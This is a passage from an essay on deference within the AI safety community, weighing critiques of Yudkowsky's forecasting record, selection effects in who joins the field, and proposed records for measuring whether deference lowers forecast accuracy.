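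After the discussion, Garfinkel conceded that he hadn't properly weighed Yudkowsky's failed predictions against his long experience and early insights. He also said he should have explained how he chose the examples and might drop the one about rational choice. But he still thought the record showed a bias toward dramatic, overconfident predictions, and that being first to take an idea seriously doesn't make someone the best judge of whether it is true. He pointed out that one of Yudkowsky's gloomiest posts had caused a big reaction even though it contained no substantial new arguments. This is good evidence that people were influenced by who Yudkowsky was as well as by his arguments, though it doesn't show that they became less accurate.

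### The case for the community's deference

Most of the community's deference is plausibly by novices to specialists. If the specialists don't defer to the novices in return, they won't mistake their own opinions, repeated by novices, for further support. If 95 novices each copy one of five independent specialists, the community still has the five judgments it started with.

The specialists also disagree sharply. Garfinkel and Yudkowsky gave risk estimates near opposite ends of the scale. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, rejects several views that some of her colleagues hold, such as that involving the public would be dangerous. She also thinks that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than avoiding excessive regulation. These disagreements appeared on the community's own forums, and some of Yudkowsky's harshest critics share his concern about AI.

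A small field can also get more done if its members share some assumptions. Few people took AI risk seriously in the 2000s. Yudkowsky's essays gave those people a common account of the problem and persuaded others to work on it. If everyone had started from a different account, they might have struggled to build on one another's research or to form an organization large enough to do research at all. The superforecasters' record suggests that the field would have started late if it had waited for a broader consensus.

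Beginners' own attempts are often poor, too. In the survey that Epoch AI analyzed, some people predicted a score on the machine-learning test above 1.82, the theoretical maximum implied by the survey's information, apparently without checking. Some of those who predicted very low scores gave no reason except that they were guessing. A newcomer who repeats an expert's figure will often be closer to the truth.

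This is a good defense of how beginners behave, but specialists start out as beginners, and some keep the views they borrowed. If two of the five specialists retire and are replaced by two followers of one of the other three, who don't rethink the question, the five judgments count as only 2.3 independent ones. TsviBT's example is of this kind, because he was doing research full-time by then. Disagreement among leaders also doesn't protect against assumptions they all share.

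### Why the loss is hard to measure

It is hard to tell whether deference has made the AI safety community less accurate, because there is no similar community that deferred less to compare it with. AI researchers in general expected much slower progress, but they differ from safety researchers in many ways besides how they defer. It is also unclear what would have happened without Yudkowsky. TsviBT credits him with doing more than anyone else to make a political solution possible, while a commenter on TsviBT's post suspects that his warnings mainly drew talented young people into building AI.

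Even with a comparison group, there would be too few settled questions to tell whether deference has made the community less accurate. Suppose an independent community would be right about 80 percent of strategic questions and a deferential one about 70 percent. An 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance would require about 290 settled questions from each community. Hardly any of the AI safety community's large strategic questions have clear answers yet.

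People also join the community because of what they already believe, and the resulting agreement can look like deference. Suppose 100 people study AI risk separately, and sixty put the chance of catastrophe at 2 percent, thirty at 10 percent and ten at 40 percent. If none of the first group, half of the second and all of the third go into AI safety, those who join will have an average estimate of 22 percent, compared with about 8 percent for all 100, even though nobody copied anyone. The higher figure could still be closer to the truth, but the agreement among those who joined isn't good evidence for it.

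Better records could get around some of these problems:

| What to examine | Suggests a loss | Suggests no loss |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers' private forecasts, when they join and later | Their later forecasts have a less accurate average | Their later forecasts have a more accurate average |
| Forecasts by a leader's followers | They repeat the leader's errors and do worse than other members | They do at least as well as other members |
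| Changes of strategy | People switch soon after a leader does and can't name new evidence | People switch at different times, for reasons they can defend |
| Old objections that the community ignored | Most turn out to be right | Most turn out to be wrong |
| Approaches that leaders dismissed | Outsiders make them work with little money | They fail even with good funding |

The second of these would be the easiest to study. AI Digest has continued its survey in 2026 and could ask respondents, before they give their forecasts, whom they defer to. A year later, anyone could compare the accuracy of people who deferred to Kokotajlo with that of people who worked out their own dates. This would be the first direct measurement of whether deference makes this community's forecasts better or worse, though it wouldn't settle the argument about strategy.
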